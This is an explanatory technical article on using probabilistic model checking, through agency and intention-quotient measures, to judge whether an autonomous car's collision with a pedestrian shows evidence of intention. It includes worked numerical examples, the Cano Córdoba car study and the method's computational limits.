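# Limits of probabilistic model checking for verifying an agent's intention: cost, the environment model and missing beliefs

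## What does it mean to verify an agent's intention by model checking?

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to reach a specified condition, given a complete mathematical model of the system and of the chance events that affect it. It is one of the formal methods, mathematical techniques that engineers have long used to prove that designs such as avionics controllers and medical devices meet their specifications. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues proposed using it instead to judge, after an autonomous system has done harm, whether its decisions look aimed at that harm. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), restated the method and revised parts of it.

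In the example both works use, an autonomous car hits a pedestrian who is crossing the road, and an investigator has to decide whether the outcome was intended, negligent or accidental. Courts already draw such distinctions for people and attach different consequences to them. There was no comprehensive liability framework for autonomous agents when Cano Córdoba wrote, but he thinks it reasonable to hold the maker of an agent that harms intentionally to a higher standard than the maker of one that harms by negligence or accident. Investigators examine intention after the event because verifying the software of such agents beforehand is often infeasible. The method does not determine who is responsible or who has to pay.

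### Where a program keeps its intentions

The investigator could read the intention directly in one family of software, belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, which derive their actions from explicit records of what the program takes to be true, what it is supposed to achieve, and what it has settled on doing. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argued that a program acting in a changing world needs all three records, and used air traffic control as their example. A system that schedules landings cannot sense the whole wind field at once, so it needs a stored picture of the world that it can update (its beliefs). It also needs a record of its objectives, such as landing a certain flight at 19:00 (its desires). It has no time to recompute the entire schedule whenever the wind changes, but following an old schedule regardless of changes would be dangerous. It therefore keeps a record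 of the course of action it has chosen (its intention) and drops that course only under certain conditions.

In the architecture that Rao and Georgeff propose, each of these records is a data structure that can be updated and queried. The program repeatedly reads new events, generates options, selects some of them, adds those to the intention structure, executes an action if one is due, and deletes the intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, had a scheduling component that kept to its landing sequence until it believed that all aircraft had landed in that order, or no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. Anyone who wanted to know what the scheduler was trying to do could have looked up the sequence. More recently, the release notes of Jason (2024), an interpreter for a BDI programming language,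 list a built-in action for inspecting the state of a program's intentions.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore call BDI agents an easy case, because one can read their intentions directly from the code. That is true of the architecture just described, but Rao and Georgeff point out that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a separate data structure for each. They chose to include separate structures, which make the intentions readable, because this helps when the system has to communicate with people and because they expected it to simplify maintenance and verification.

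Nobody makes that decision for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high long-term reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the agent's action in each state of the world. No part of the policy is labelled as a goal, and any planning the agent does is implicit in the actions it picks. An investigator therefore has to start from those actions and compare them with what the agent could have done instead.

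### From a model to a probability

To make that comparison exact, the investigator needs a model of the world in which the agent acted. The method models this world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function *P*, where *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that the next state is *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A state represents one way the world can be, and it must include all the information the agent can use to choose its action. The past matters only through what the current state records.

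A toy model with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. A car approaches a crosswalk on a wet road and can either brake or coast. It reaches the crosswalk either slow or fast, and there it can again brake or coast. The run ends when the car hits a pedestrian or passes.

| State | Next state if the car brakes | Next state if the car coasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approaching | slow (0.9) or fast (0.1) | fast (1) |
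| Slow | passed (1) | hit (0.1) or passed (0.9) |
| Fast | hit (0.2) or passed (0.8) | hit (0.5) or passed (0.5) |

A policy assigns one action to each state. For example, "coast while approaching, then brake" is the policy of a car that brakes late. A trace is the sequence of states in a run, such as approaching, fast, hit. The target set contains the states that count as the event under investigation. Here it contains only "hit", but in a realistic model it would contain every combination of positions and speeds that amounts to a collision.

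The reachability probability is the probability that an agent following a given policy from a given state ever enters the target set. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, so the probability can be computed by multiplying the transition probabilities along each path to the target and adding up the results. The car that brakes late always arrives fast and then hits the pedestrian with probability 0.2. A car that always brakes arrives slow nine times in ten, in which case it never hits the pedestrian, and fast one time in ten, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A car that always coasts has a reachability probability of 0.5. The model allows eight deterministic policies (two actions in each of three states), and their reachability probabilities range from 0.02 to 0.5.

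A probabilistic model checker does this work for models far too large to handle on paper. Its input is the complete MDP, a target set, and either one policy or a set of policies to compare. For a single policy it returns the probability of reaching the target set from each state, and for a set of policies it returns the highest and lowest values that any policy in the set can attain. The result covers every run that the model permits, whereas driving a simulated car many times and counting the collisions would cover only the runs that happened to occur. As Cano Córdoba warns about formal methods in general, the guarantee holds inside the model, and how far it applies to a real road depends on how well the model describes that road.

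All three cars above can produce the trace "approaching, fast, hit". The careful one produces it with probability 0.02, when it brakes twice on the wet road without effect. So the investigator cannot tell from the record of the accident which kind of car was involved. The probabilities can at least distinguish the three policies, because they account for what each car would have done in the runs that did not happen.

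### Intention as a set of states

Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately define intention narrowly, as a set of states that the agent has committed to reaching. Under this definition, a car intends a collision if it has committed to entering the collision states. They credit the definition to Rao and Georgeff, whose original notion was considerably richer.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines an agent's intentions in terms of possible worlds. The agent has a set of worlds that it believes it may be in, each a branching tree of possible futures. Removing the branches that the agent does not desire leaves its goals. Narrowing these further leaves the worlds that it "has committed to attempt to realize", and the agent intends whatever is true in all of them. An intention defined this way depends on the agent's beliefs and on the path it means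 to take, so reducing it to a set of end states omits both.

Reducing intention to reachability probabilities loses a distinction that Rao and Georgeff wanted their logic to allow. A patient can believe that having a tooth filled always causes pain, and intend the filling without intending the pain. If two events always occur together in the model, every policy reaches them with the same probability, so comparing policies cannot show which of the two the agent intended.

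The reduction connects intentions to MDPs, and Simari and Parsons (2006) had already worked out much of this connection in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*. They too treat an intention as a state that the agent has committed to bring about, and they study the plans a BDI agent makes to get there. If the agent always selects the best intention and then the best plan for it, as measured by the MDP's rewards, and both approaches break ties in the same way, then each action in the plan is the one an optimal policy prescribes in that state. They also give a procedure for deriving an intention from a policy. Starting from the agent's current state, one follows the policy, assuming that each action has its most likely outcome, until the value of the states stops rising. The state at that point is the intention. Their later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention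 Model*, presents such mappings in both directions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues name the book as the closest relative of their own work, but object that the mapping holds only for optimal policies, which real agents seldom have.

For an agent that knows its environment perfectly and carries out its aims optimally, the bridge suggests that if the agent intends to reach the target set, its policy must reach that set with the highest possible probability from every state. The 2023 paper states only this direction. The thesis uses "if and only if", which means that an agent whose policy maximises the probability also has the intention.

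The added direction is much harder to accept. If an event will happen whatever the agent does, every policy reaches it with probability 1. Every policy therefore maximises its probability, and under the stronger definition every agent intends it. Rao and Georgeff deliberately excluded this result, since their logic allows an agent to believe that something is inevitable without adopting it as a goal. In practice the stronger wording causes few problems, because the working version of the method also measures how much difference the agent's choices could make. It also replaces the all-or-nothing test with the intention quotient, which places the agent's policy on a scale between the worst and the best available.

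### Computed, inferred, not established

An investigator who applies the method to the toy accident could make any of three claims, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

The claim that the policy reaches the collision states with probability 0.5 can be fully verified in the sense that anyone who runs a correct model checker on the same model and policy will compute the same number.

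The statement that the policy shows evidence of an intention to collide is an inference from the computed fact that 0.5 is the highest value any policy could attain, while a value of 0.02 was available. The inference assumes that agents with a goal tend to act in ways that make the goal likely, a premise that no model checker supplies. Someone must also decide how close to the maximum a policy's value has to be to count as evidence of intention.

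The calculation cannot establish that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. In the toy model, coasting throughout is the policy most likely to hit the pedestrian, but it is presumably also the quickest way past the crosswalk. A manufacturer who rewarded only short journey times could end up with this policy, and every reachability probability would be the same as for a car designed to hit pedestrians.

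Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find evidence of intention, which the 2023 paper describes as incomplete. The thesis explains that they are cautious because the method contains no model of the agent's beliefs or reasoning, and because a random agent might by chance behave just as an intentional one would. Their wording is sometimes less careful. The poster for the 2023 paper says that they can determine only evidence of intentional behaviour, but then gives a decision rule under which a high enough score means that reaching the target set "is considered intentional". Someone who sees only the output of that rule, in a courtroom for example, could well take it for a finding about the car's purpose.

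The same poster lists three limits of the method. Exact probabilistic model checking takes a lot of computation because it has to cover the whole model. The analyst must already have a correct model of the environment, with the agent's policy expressed in it, and in many real cases no such model is available. The calculation also leaves out the agent's own beliefs, although an agent that intends an event must believe that its actions are a good way to bring it about.

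## How does the method turn probabilities into evidence of intention?

In the 2023 paper, Cano Córdoba and colleagues turn their definition of intention for an ideal agent into a test for a single state. A policy shows evidence of intentional behaviour if it attains the highest reachability probability from that state, and evidence of non-intentional behaviour otherwise.

The second half of the test fails when an agent is even slightly less than ideal. Suppose a car following the most dangerous policy available would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.62. A car that would do so with probability 0.56 then falls into the same class as one with probability 0.06. Cano Córdoba dropped the second half in his thesis, and both works relax the first half before they use it.

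The thesis gives three reasons why an agent that does intend an event may fall short of the maximum. Its developers may have stopped training before the policy was optimal. They may have trained it for several goals at once, so that it gives up some chance of reaching the event for the others. Or they may have trained it in a model that differs from the investigator's. The two models may differ only in their probabilities, for instance because conditions have changed since training, but the analysis can also introduce differences. For example, an investigator examining a car trained in a continuous simulator has to divide positions and speeds into discrete steps, which loses some detail. The 2023 paper gave a different list, which focused more on what an agent can perceive and compute: imprecise sensors, a partial view of the scene, limited computing resources, and wrong assumptions about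 other road users.

The remedy in all these cases is to measure how close the policy comes to the best one for reaching the target set, instead of asking whether it is the best. The score does not depend on why the policy falls short, so a badly trained car that aims at pedestrians can get the same score as a well-trained car that weighs hitting them against arriving early.

### Agency and the intention quotient

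Closeness to the best means little without the worst for comparison, so the method uses three probabilities for each state *s*. *P*max(*s*) and *P*min(*s*) are the highest and lowest reachability probabilities that any comparison policy attains from *s*, and *P*agent(*s*) is the probability under the agent's own policy. The agency in *s* is the width of the available range:

agency(*s*) = *P*max(*s*) − *P*min(*s*)

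An agency of 1 means the agent could have guaranteed that the event happened or that it didn't, while an agency near 0 means its choices could have made almost no difference. Agency depends only on the environment model, the target set and the comparison policies, not on the agent's own policy.

The intention quotient gives the position of the agent's policy within the range:

quotient(*s*) = (*P*agent(*s*) − *P*min(*s*)) / (*P*max(*s*) − *P*min(*s*))

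The quotient is 1 if the agent's policy makes the event as likely as possible, and 0 if it makes the event as unlikely as possible. The comparison policies must include the agent's own, or the quotient could fall outside this range. Cano Córdoba treats the quotient as the amount of evidence and the agency as the level of confidence in the assessment. An agency of 0.5 means that the choice of policy could shift the probability of a collision by 50 percentage points. Unlike statistical confidence, it doesn't measure how likely the verdict is to be right.

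Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a problem that arises without such a comparison. She works with intention-aware policy graphs, a related method that uses recorded behaviour to estimate how likely an agent is to bring about a desirable situation, and treats that probability as the strength of the intention. A high probability can mean that the agent is trying hard or merely that the situation is easy to reach, and the probability alone is not enough to tell which. She is developing a remedy that compares it with the highest probability the agent could have attained if it had been free to choose every action. The intention quotient also uses the lowest attainable probability.

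Cano Córdoba proves that the first calculation also shows whether the car was trying to avoid the pedestrian. Replacing the probability of reaching the target set with the probability of avoiding it leaves the agency unchanged and changes the quotient to 1 minus its old value. For example, a quotient of 0.1 towards a collision is a quotient of 0.9 towards avoiding one. A low quotient therefore indicates more than the absence of an intention to collide, because the policy has to be close to the best available for avoiding a collision. A driver who didn't care whether the car hit the pedestrian would tend to have a quotient somewhere in the middle of the range.

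### A two-stage example

A second toy model, again with invented numbers, is small enough to work through by hand. A car approaching a crosswalk can brake or coast. It reaches the crosswalk either slow or fast, and can then brake or coast again.

| State | Next state if the car brakes | Next state if the car coasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far | slow (0.8) or fast (0.2) | slow (0.3) or fast (0.7) |
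| Slow | passed (1) | hit (0.2) or passed (0.8) |
| Fast | hit (0.3) or passed (0.7) | hit (0.8) or passed (0.2) |

The calculation runs backwards, from the crosswalk to the start. At "slow", the car hits the pedestrian with probability 0 if it brakes and 0.2 if it coasts, so the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 0.2. At "fast", the minimum is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.8. What happens after either state does not depend on how the car got there, so the method can calculate the values at "far" directly from these.

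To find the maximum, we assume that the car will behave as dangerously as it can at the crosswalk. Coasting at "far" then gives 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 and braking gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the maximum is 0.62. To find the minimum, we assume that the car will be as careful as it can at the crosswalk. Braking at "far" then gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and coasting gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the minimum is 0.06. The agency at "far" is 0.62 − 0.06 = 0.56.

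A car that coasts everywhere except at "fast", where it brakes, hits the pedestrian with probability 0.2 from "slow" and 0.3 from "fast". From "far", the probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.27. The car's quotient there is (0.27 − 0.06) / 0.56 = 0.375.

| State | Minimum | Maximum | Agency | This car | Quotient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.375 |
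| Slow | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0/0 |
| Passed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

The rows for "slow" and "fast" show the problem that Montese describes. The car is more likely to hit the pedestrian from "fast" (0.3) than from "slow" (0.2), although it is doing everything it can to avoid a collision at "fast" and everything it can to cause one at "slow". The quotients reflect this difference, with 0 at "fast" and 1 at "slow". Dividing by the maximum alone would give 0.375 at "fast", which wrongly suggests that the car is making some effort to collide.

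The quotient at "far" covers everything the car would do from there on, not just its action there. This car coasts at "far", as the most dangerous policy does, and its quotient is as low as 0.375 only because it will brake if it turns out to be going fast. A car that coasts at "far" and at "fast", and brakes only at "slow", has a probability of 0.56 and a quotient of about 0.89. The strict test put that car in the same class as the most careful one.

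The quotient is undefined in the last two rows. Once the car has hit the pedestrian, every policy has reached the target set with probability 1, so agency is zero and the quotient is 0/0. The same happens once the car has safely passed, and in any other state where the event is inevitable or impossible.

### From single states to a trace

The record of an accident is a trace of several states, and the method combines their scores into one agency and one quotient. For a trace of *n* states, the agency is the plain average:

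agency(trace) = [agency(*s*₁) + … + agency(*sₙ*)] / *n*

The quotient is a weighted average, in which each state counts in proportion to its agency:

quotient(trace) = [agency(*s*₁) × quotient(*s*₁) + … + agency(*sₙ*) × quotient(*sₙ*)] / [agency(*s*₁) + … + agency(*sₙ*)]

The quotients are weighted by agency because a state in which the agent could have changed a lot reveals more about it than a state in which it could have changed little. The weighting also avoids the undefined quotients of states with zero agency. Agency times quotient equals *P*agent − *P*min, so one can add up these differences along the trace and divide by the sum of the agencies, without calculating a quotient for any single state. A state with zero agency adds nothing to either sum. The overall quotient is undefined only if every state in the trace has zero agency.

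For the trace "far, fast, hit", the quotient of the car in the example is (0.21 + 0 + 0) / (0.56 + 0.5 + 0), which is about 0.20. If the same car had hit the pedestrian after passing through "slow", its quotient would be (0.21 + 0.2 + 0) / (0.56 + 0.2 + 0), which is about 0.54. Without the weights it would be 0.69, because the 1 at "slow" would count as much as the 0.375 at "far", although the car had far less influence at "slow". The same policy can therefore look careful in one accident and ambiguous in another.

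The same formulas apply to any set of states. Cano Córdoba suggests using them for all states within a certain distance of the target set, for example to study how a car behaves near a wall and ignore the rest of its driving.

### Thresholds and verdicts

To reach a verdict from the two numbers, the investigator sets a lower and an upper threshold for the quotient and one threshold for the agency.

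| Agency of the trace | Quotient of the trace | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At or above its threshold | At or above the upper threshold | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| At or above its threshold | At or below the lower threshold | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |
| At or above its threshold | Between the two | Not enough evidence |
| Below its threshold | Any | Not enough evidence |

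The 2023 paper also allowed verdicts on single states based only on the quotient. The thesis omits these verdicts and warns that a high value in one state may have explanations other than intention.

The mathematics does not determine the thresholds. Cano Córdoba wants people who know the application to set them, and sees this as an advantage because different proceedings require different standards of proof. A criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, could demand a higher quotient than a civil court, which decides on the balance of the evidence. The analogy is loose, since a quotient of 0.75 is a position between two extremes and does not directly correspond to a 75 per cent probability of guilt.

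With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient and 0.5 for the agency, the method reaches no verdict on the trace "far, fast, hit". The quotient of 0.20 is low enough to count as evidence of non-intentional behaviour, but the agency is (0.56 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 0.35, which is below the threshold. The zero is the agency at the collision, when the car has no choices left. If only "far" and "fast" were averaged, the agency would be 0.53, which is above the threshold, and the method would find evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

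The verdict can depend on whether one counts the final state. Both works define the examined trace as one that ends in the target set, and average the agency over all its states. Read strictly, this means the collision always lowers the average, most of all in short traces. The verdict can also depend on where the trace begins. An investigator who starts the record a few seconds earlier, when the car was still too far away to affect the outcome much, adds states with little agency and can push the average below the threshold. Neither work gives a rule for choosing the starting point.

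Averages also leave out the order of events, which matters in theories of intention centred on commitment. The thesis therefore defines an agent as committed to an event if, from some point in the trace onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold in every state where the event is still possible but not yet practically certain. An agent can still count as committed if it gives up a goal that has become impossible, or turns to other things once the goal is practically certain.

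As written, this definition is too easy to satisfy. If the trace ends in the target set, the final state can be chosen as the starting point. The event is certain there, so the exception applies and the condition holds whatever the agent did before. The car in the example would count as committed to hitting the pedestrian, although it braked at "fast" and had a quotient of 0 there. A usable version would have to require that the outcome remain uncertain for some time after the starting point. This flaw does not affect the verdicts, which do not rely on the definition.

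### Counterfactual traces

If the trace is inconclusive, the investigator examines variants of the accident, called counterfactual traces. While the quotient compares the agent with other possible agents in the same situation, a counterfactual trace places the same agent in a slightly different situation, where its choices may have mattered more.

A human expert can propose such variants by asking, for instance, what would have happened if the pedestrian had come into view earlier or the car had been driving more slowly. The expert then translates each question into a trace of the model. Proposing variants this way takes a lot of the expert's time, so the two works also describe ways to generate them automatically.

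The method in the car study splits the variables describing a state into two groups. In the thesis's terms, integral variables carry the sequence of events, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and peripheral variables describe surroundings that stay fixed throughout, such as the amount of water on the road. (The 2023 paper instead used "integral" for the variables it changed.) A counterfactual trace repeats the original's integral values step by step but gives the peripheral variables new values, which stay constant along the trace and fall within ranges set by the analyst. The trace must still end in the target set, and at each step some action must have a nonzero probability of leading to the next state.

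That action need not be the one the agent would have chosen. A cautious car might never arrive at a wet crosswalk at full speed, but an analyst can still assume that state and calculate what the car would do next. This lets the analyst compare several agents on a single trace, but an agent's score can then depend on states it would never have entered by itself. If the agent learned its policy by trial and error, it had little practice in those states, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of any aim.

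Another automatic method accepts every possible trace that stays within a fixed distance of the original at each step and ends in the target set. This requires a measure of distance between states. Where no natural measure exists, one can derive a distance from the MDP by measuring how similarly two states behave. Such distances take a lot of computation, and it is hard to explain why two particular states count as close.

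Whichever method the analyst uses, the new traces come in batches of a fixed size. After each batch the analyst averages the agency and the quotient over all the traces so far, including the original, and compares the averages with the thresholds again. The loop ends when there is a verdict or the number of traces reaches a preset limit. Neither work corrects for this repeated checking. If an agent's long-run average lies just below the upper threshold, the running average may cross it by chance after any batch, and the analyst stops as soon as it does. Both works also let the analyst favour traces with high agency, which brings a verdict sooner but makes the sample less representative of the circumstances in which the accident could have happened.

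The two works are vague about how to average the quotient over several traces. One could take the plain average of the traces' quotients, or pool all the states and weight them by agency as before. For the two toy accidents above, the plain average would be 0.37 and the pooled average 0.34. The gap would be wider if some traces had very little agency, as the original trace in the car study does.

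### The car study

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian crossing the road. The road has a crosswalk, a slippery stretch and a parked truck that blocks the view. In their model, the road is 60 metres long, and the car has a position in whole metres and a speed in whole metres per second, from 0 to 5. At each step the car accelerates, brakes or coasts. On the dry part of the road, accelerating and braking change the speed by 1 or 2 metres per second at random, and coasting either keeps the speed or lowers it by 1. On the slippery part, accelerating and braking may have no effect. The pedestrian is part of the environment and randomly moves one metre in any direction or stays still, but tends to use the crosswalk and keep clear of the car.

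The resulting MDP has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions, small enough for the model checker to answer most queries in under a second. The target set contains the states in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road or across it. The comparison policies exclude any that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. The thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient and 0.5 for the agency, which Cano Córdoba calls "reasonable arbitrary choices".

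The car was programmed to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose. On the original trace, its quotient was 0.73, which means its policy was close to the most dangerous one available. Its agency was 0.18, which means even the most careful policy would have done little better. The method reached no verdict because the agency was too low and the quotient was also slightly too low.

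The researchers then generated counterfactual traces in batches of five, drawing the values of five peripheral variables uniformly at random from their ranges.

| Variable | Original trace | Range in the counterfactual traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the slippery stretch (metres) | 20 | 10 to 30 |
| End of the slippery stretch (metres) | 45 | 35 to 55 |
| Slipperiness (1 = not slippery) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
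| Pedestrian's disregard for the car (0 = fully cautious, 1 = ignores the car) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocking the view | yes | yes or no |

They repeated the whole procedure five times. The averages over these runs, with standard deviations, were as follows.

| Traces, including the original | Quotient | Agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.02 |
| 11 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.03 |
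| 16 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 |

At 21 traces, the average quotient and the agency had both reached their thresholds, so the method found evidence of intentional behaviour. The quotient had been high enough since the first batch, and the loop continued only because the agency was too low. Agency tends to be high when the slippery stretch is short and mild, the truck is gone and the pedestrian pays little attention to the car, because the outcome then depends mostly on the driver.

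The agency only just reached its threshold, so how it is averaged matters here, as it did in the toy example. The poster by Cano Córdoba and colleagues plots traces of six states. If the sixth is the collision and the published averages include it, leaving it out would raise every agency figure by a fifth. The figure at 11 traces would rise from 0.44 to 0.53, and the verdict would have come two batches earlier.

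The rise in agency is also odd, because batches drawn from the same ranges with equal probabilities should have about the same average agency. The table implies an average of about 0.36 for the first five counterfactual traces and about 0.57 for each later batch. With standard deviations this small, chance is an unlikely explanation, and neither the paper nor the thesis comments on the difference.

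The researchers also put two other cars through the same accident, one that drives as fast as possible with very little regard for the pedestrian, and one that drives safely.

| Car | Traces used | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits the pedestrian on purpose | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Fast and careless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
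| Safe | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

(The figures for the first car differ slightly from the averages in the previous table, probably because they come from a single run.)

The three cars are almost impossible to tell apart on the original trace because all their probabilities fall within a narrow range, but the same three policies have clearly different probabilities on a counterfactual trace with high agency. This is the best argument in the study for using counterfactual traces, and it does not depend on the choice of thresholds.

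The verdicts depend on the two thresholds. The analysis of the careless car reached its limit of 100 traces with the quotient settling at about 0.53. More traces would not have helped, because there was plenty of agency and the quotient lies between the thresholds. "Not enough evidence" is a misleading label for this result, since a stable middling score is informative, and Cano Córdoba suggests elsewhere in the thesis that it may be a sign of recklessness or negligence. If an investigator lowered the upper threshold to 0.5, by a loose analogy with the civil standard of proof, the verdict for the careless car would be intentional behaviour.

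The agency threshold has just as much influence. Agency does not depend on the agent's policy, so the careless car's average of 0.64 over 100 traces is also a good estimate of what the other two cars would have averaged over that many traces. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the loop would probably have run to its limit for all three cars without reaching a verdict, even on the car built to hit people.

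According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, Cano Córdoba and colleagues show in the case study how the method can distinguish intentional from accidental collisions. The results put the three cars in the right order and far apart. But the researchers wrote the cars' policies by hand to behave in these three ways, and also made up the trace. A policy written to hit pedestrians whenever it can will be close to the policy that maximises the probability of hitting them, so a high quotient was to be expected. The study doesn't test the harder cases, which are trained agents whose aims nobody knows in advance. Cano Córdoba calls the study a simple toy example, says that the results only agree with how he and his colleagues designed the cars, and leaves agents trained by reinforcement learning to future work.

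He also says that a more thorough validation would involve an experiment in which people judge how intentional different agents' behaviour looks, to compare their judgements with the quotients. He did not run this experiment. It would test whether the quotients match ordinary judgements of intention, and it could give the thresholds some basis beyond the analyst's choice. However, people who watch a car hit someone can also misjudge its purpose.

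## Why is the computation costly, and when does the cost matter?

Cano Córdoba lists computation among the limits of his method, calling it both costly and polynomial. Both descriptions are right. The computation time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which computer scientists usually regard as tractable. But the input is a list of every state in the model, and that list grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the world.

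### Three ways to compute the probability

The polynomial bound comes from linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the model checker Storm, give the linear program for the highest reachability probability. It has one unknown, *x*(*s*), for each state *s*. The unknown is 1 for states in the target set and 0 for states with no path to it. For every other state, each available action *a* adds a constraint:

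*x*(*s*) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *x*(*s′*)

The sum is over all possible next states *s′*. The program then minimises the total of all the unknowns. The constraints keep each unknown at least as high as the most dangerous action would make it, and minimising the total lowers each one to exactly that level.

In the two-stage crosswalk example, the constraints at "fast" are *x* ≥ 0.3 for braking and *x* ≥ 0.8 for coasting, so the solution there is 0.8. At "slow" it is 0.2. At "far" the constraints become *x* ≥ 0.32 and *x* ≥ 0.62, which gives the same maximum of 0.62 as the earlier calculation by hand. To find the lowest probability, one first sets the unknown to 0 wherever some policy is certain to avoid the target set, then reverses the inequalities and maximises the total. Both linear programs have one unknown per state and one constraint per state-action pair, and known algorithms solve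 linear programs in polynomial time.

Policy iteration starts from any policy and improves it. Suppose the car starts with a policy of always braking, which hits the pedestrian with probability 0.06 from "far", 0 from "slow" and 0.3 from "fast". In each state, the algorithm looks for an action that would raise this probability if the car took it once and then went back to braking. Coasting raises it in all three states, to 0.21, 0.2 and 0.8. The new policy therefore coasts everywhere, and it hits the pedestrian with probability 0.62 from "far". No further change raises the probability from any state, so this is the most dangerous policy. The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many policies and each new one improves on the last.

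Value iteration assigns 1 to the target states and 0 to all others, then updates the values in rounds. In each round, every state receives the highest value that any of its actions achieves, calculated from the previous round's values. After *i* rounds, the value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the target set within *i* steps. In the example, the first round gives 0.2 at "slow" and 0.8 at "fast", and the second gives 0.62 at "far". No run in this model takes more than two steps to reach the target, so these values are exact. If a run can revisit a state, the values approach the true ones from below and may never reach them exactly.

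Most modern tools mainly use value iteration because it scales best in practice, according to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026). In an example from the Storm tutorial, a model of a children's board game with about 22,500 states, value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds. The model in the car study is about five times as large, so Cano Córdoba's report that single calls generally took less than a second is plausible.

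### How the number of states grows

The car study has one pedestrian, who can stand at any of 61 × 16 = 976 points on a grid. Adding a second, who could stand at any of the same points, would multiply the number of states by up to 976, from 120,000 to about 117 million. A third would bring it to about 114 billion. Reducing the grid spacing from a metre to half a metre would also make the original model nearly eight times as large, because the pedestrian would have almost four times as many positions and the car twice as many along the road.

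These figures are upper limits, because many combinations never occur. The published ranges for the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position allow about 3.9 million combinations, but the model has 120,000 states. Neither the paper nor the thesis explains the difference. It probably arises because the tool lists only states that some run can reach, and the car more or less keeps to its lane.

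Memory can run out before time does. Model checkers very often list every state, transition and probability explicitly in memory, according to *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a common file format for such lists, and several of its authors develop the leading tools. A second pedestrian who can step in four directions or stand still would multiply the number of transitions by up to five, on top of the factor of 976, so the car study's 400,000 transitions could become almost two billion. At 8 bytes for each probability and 4 for the number of the next state, they would fill about 23 gigabytes of memory, more than the 16 gigabytes in the computer used for the study.

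An efficient general algorithm that works directly from the model's short description, without listing the states, is very unlikely to exist. A description in terms of variables can be far shorter than the list, since forty yes-or-no variables fit on a page and produce about a trillion states. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that for MDPs described in such compact ways, even approximating the best achievable reward to within a fixed margin is EXP-hard. This means that a polynomial algorithm for it would yield one for every problem solvable in exponential time, and some of those problems provably have none. The proof concerns rewards in general, of which reachability probabilities are a special case, so it does not by itself show that reachability is equally hard.

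The result concerns the worst case, and many models have structure that makes the computation easier. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 2013) shows that, for compactly described MDPs with a known starting state, one can drop every variable and value that is no longer relevant. The intention method is well suited to this because the trace begins in a known state and every later state of the trace is reachable from it.

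Modellers can also merge states that behave alike, a technique called bisimulation minimisation. Volk and colleagues shrank their board game model by 95 per cent this way without changing the answer. They also stored the game's roughly 45,000 transitions as a decision diagram, a compressed graph, with only 946 nodes.

In the intention method, merging states that offer the same possibilities preserves the highest and lowest probabilities, but not necessarily the agent's own. The agent may brake in one such state and accelerate in another. A car trained on camera images, for example, might do this because of the colour of the parked truck. The investigator then has to compute the agent's probability on the full model, or merge only those states in which the agent also behaves the same way.

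The number of states is also only a rough guide to how long the computation takes. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a continuous-time model of an attack on Bitcoin with 11,475 states, fewer than a tenth of the car study's. Storm shrank it to 7,551 states in under three seconds, and mcsta, a checker from another toolset, then took 13 seconds to calculate the probability of reaching the target within a time limit. The algorithm available in Storm had not produced an answer after two minutes, when they stopped it. Their file format lets one tool build a model and another solve it, so users can choose the fastest algorithm for each model.

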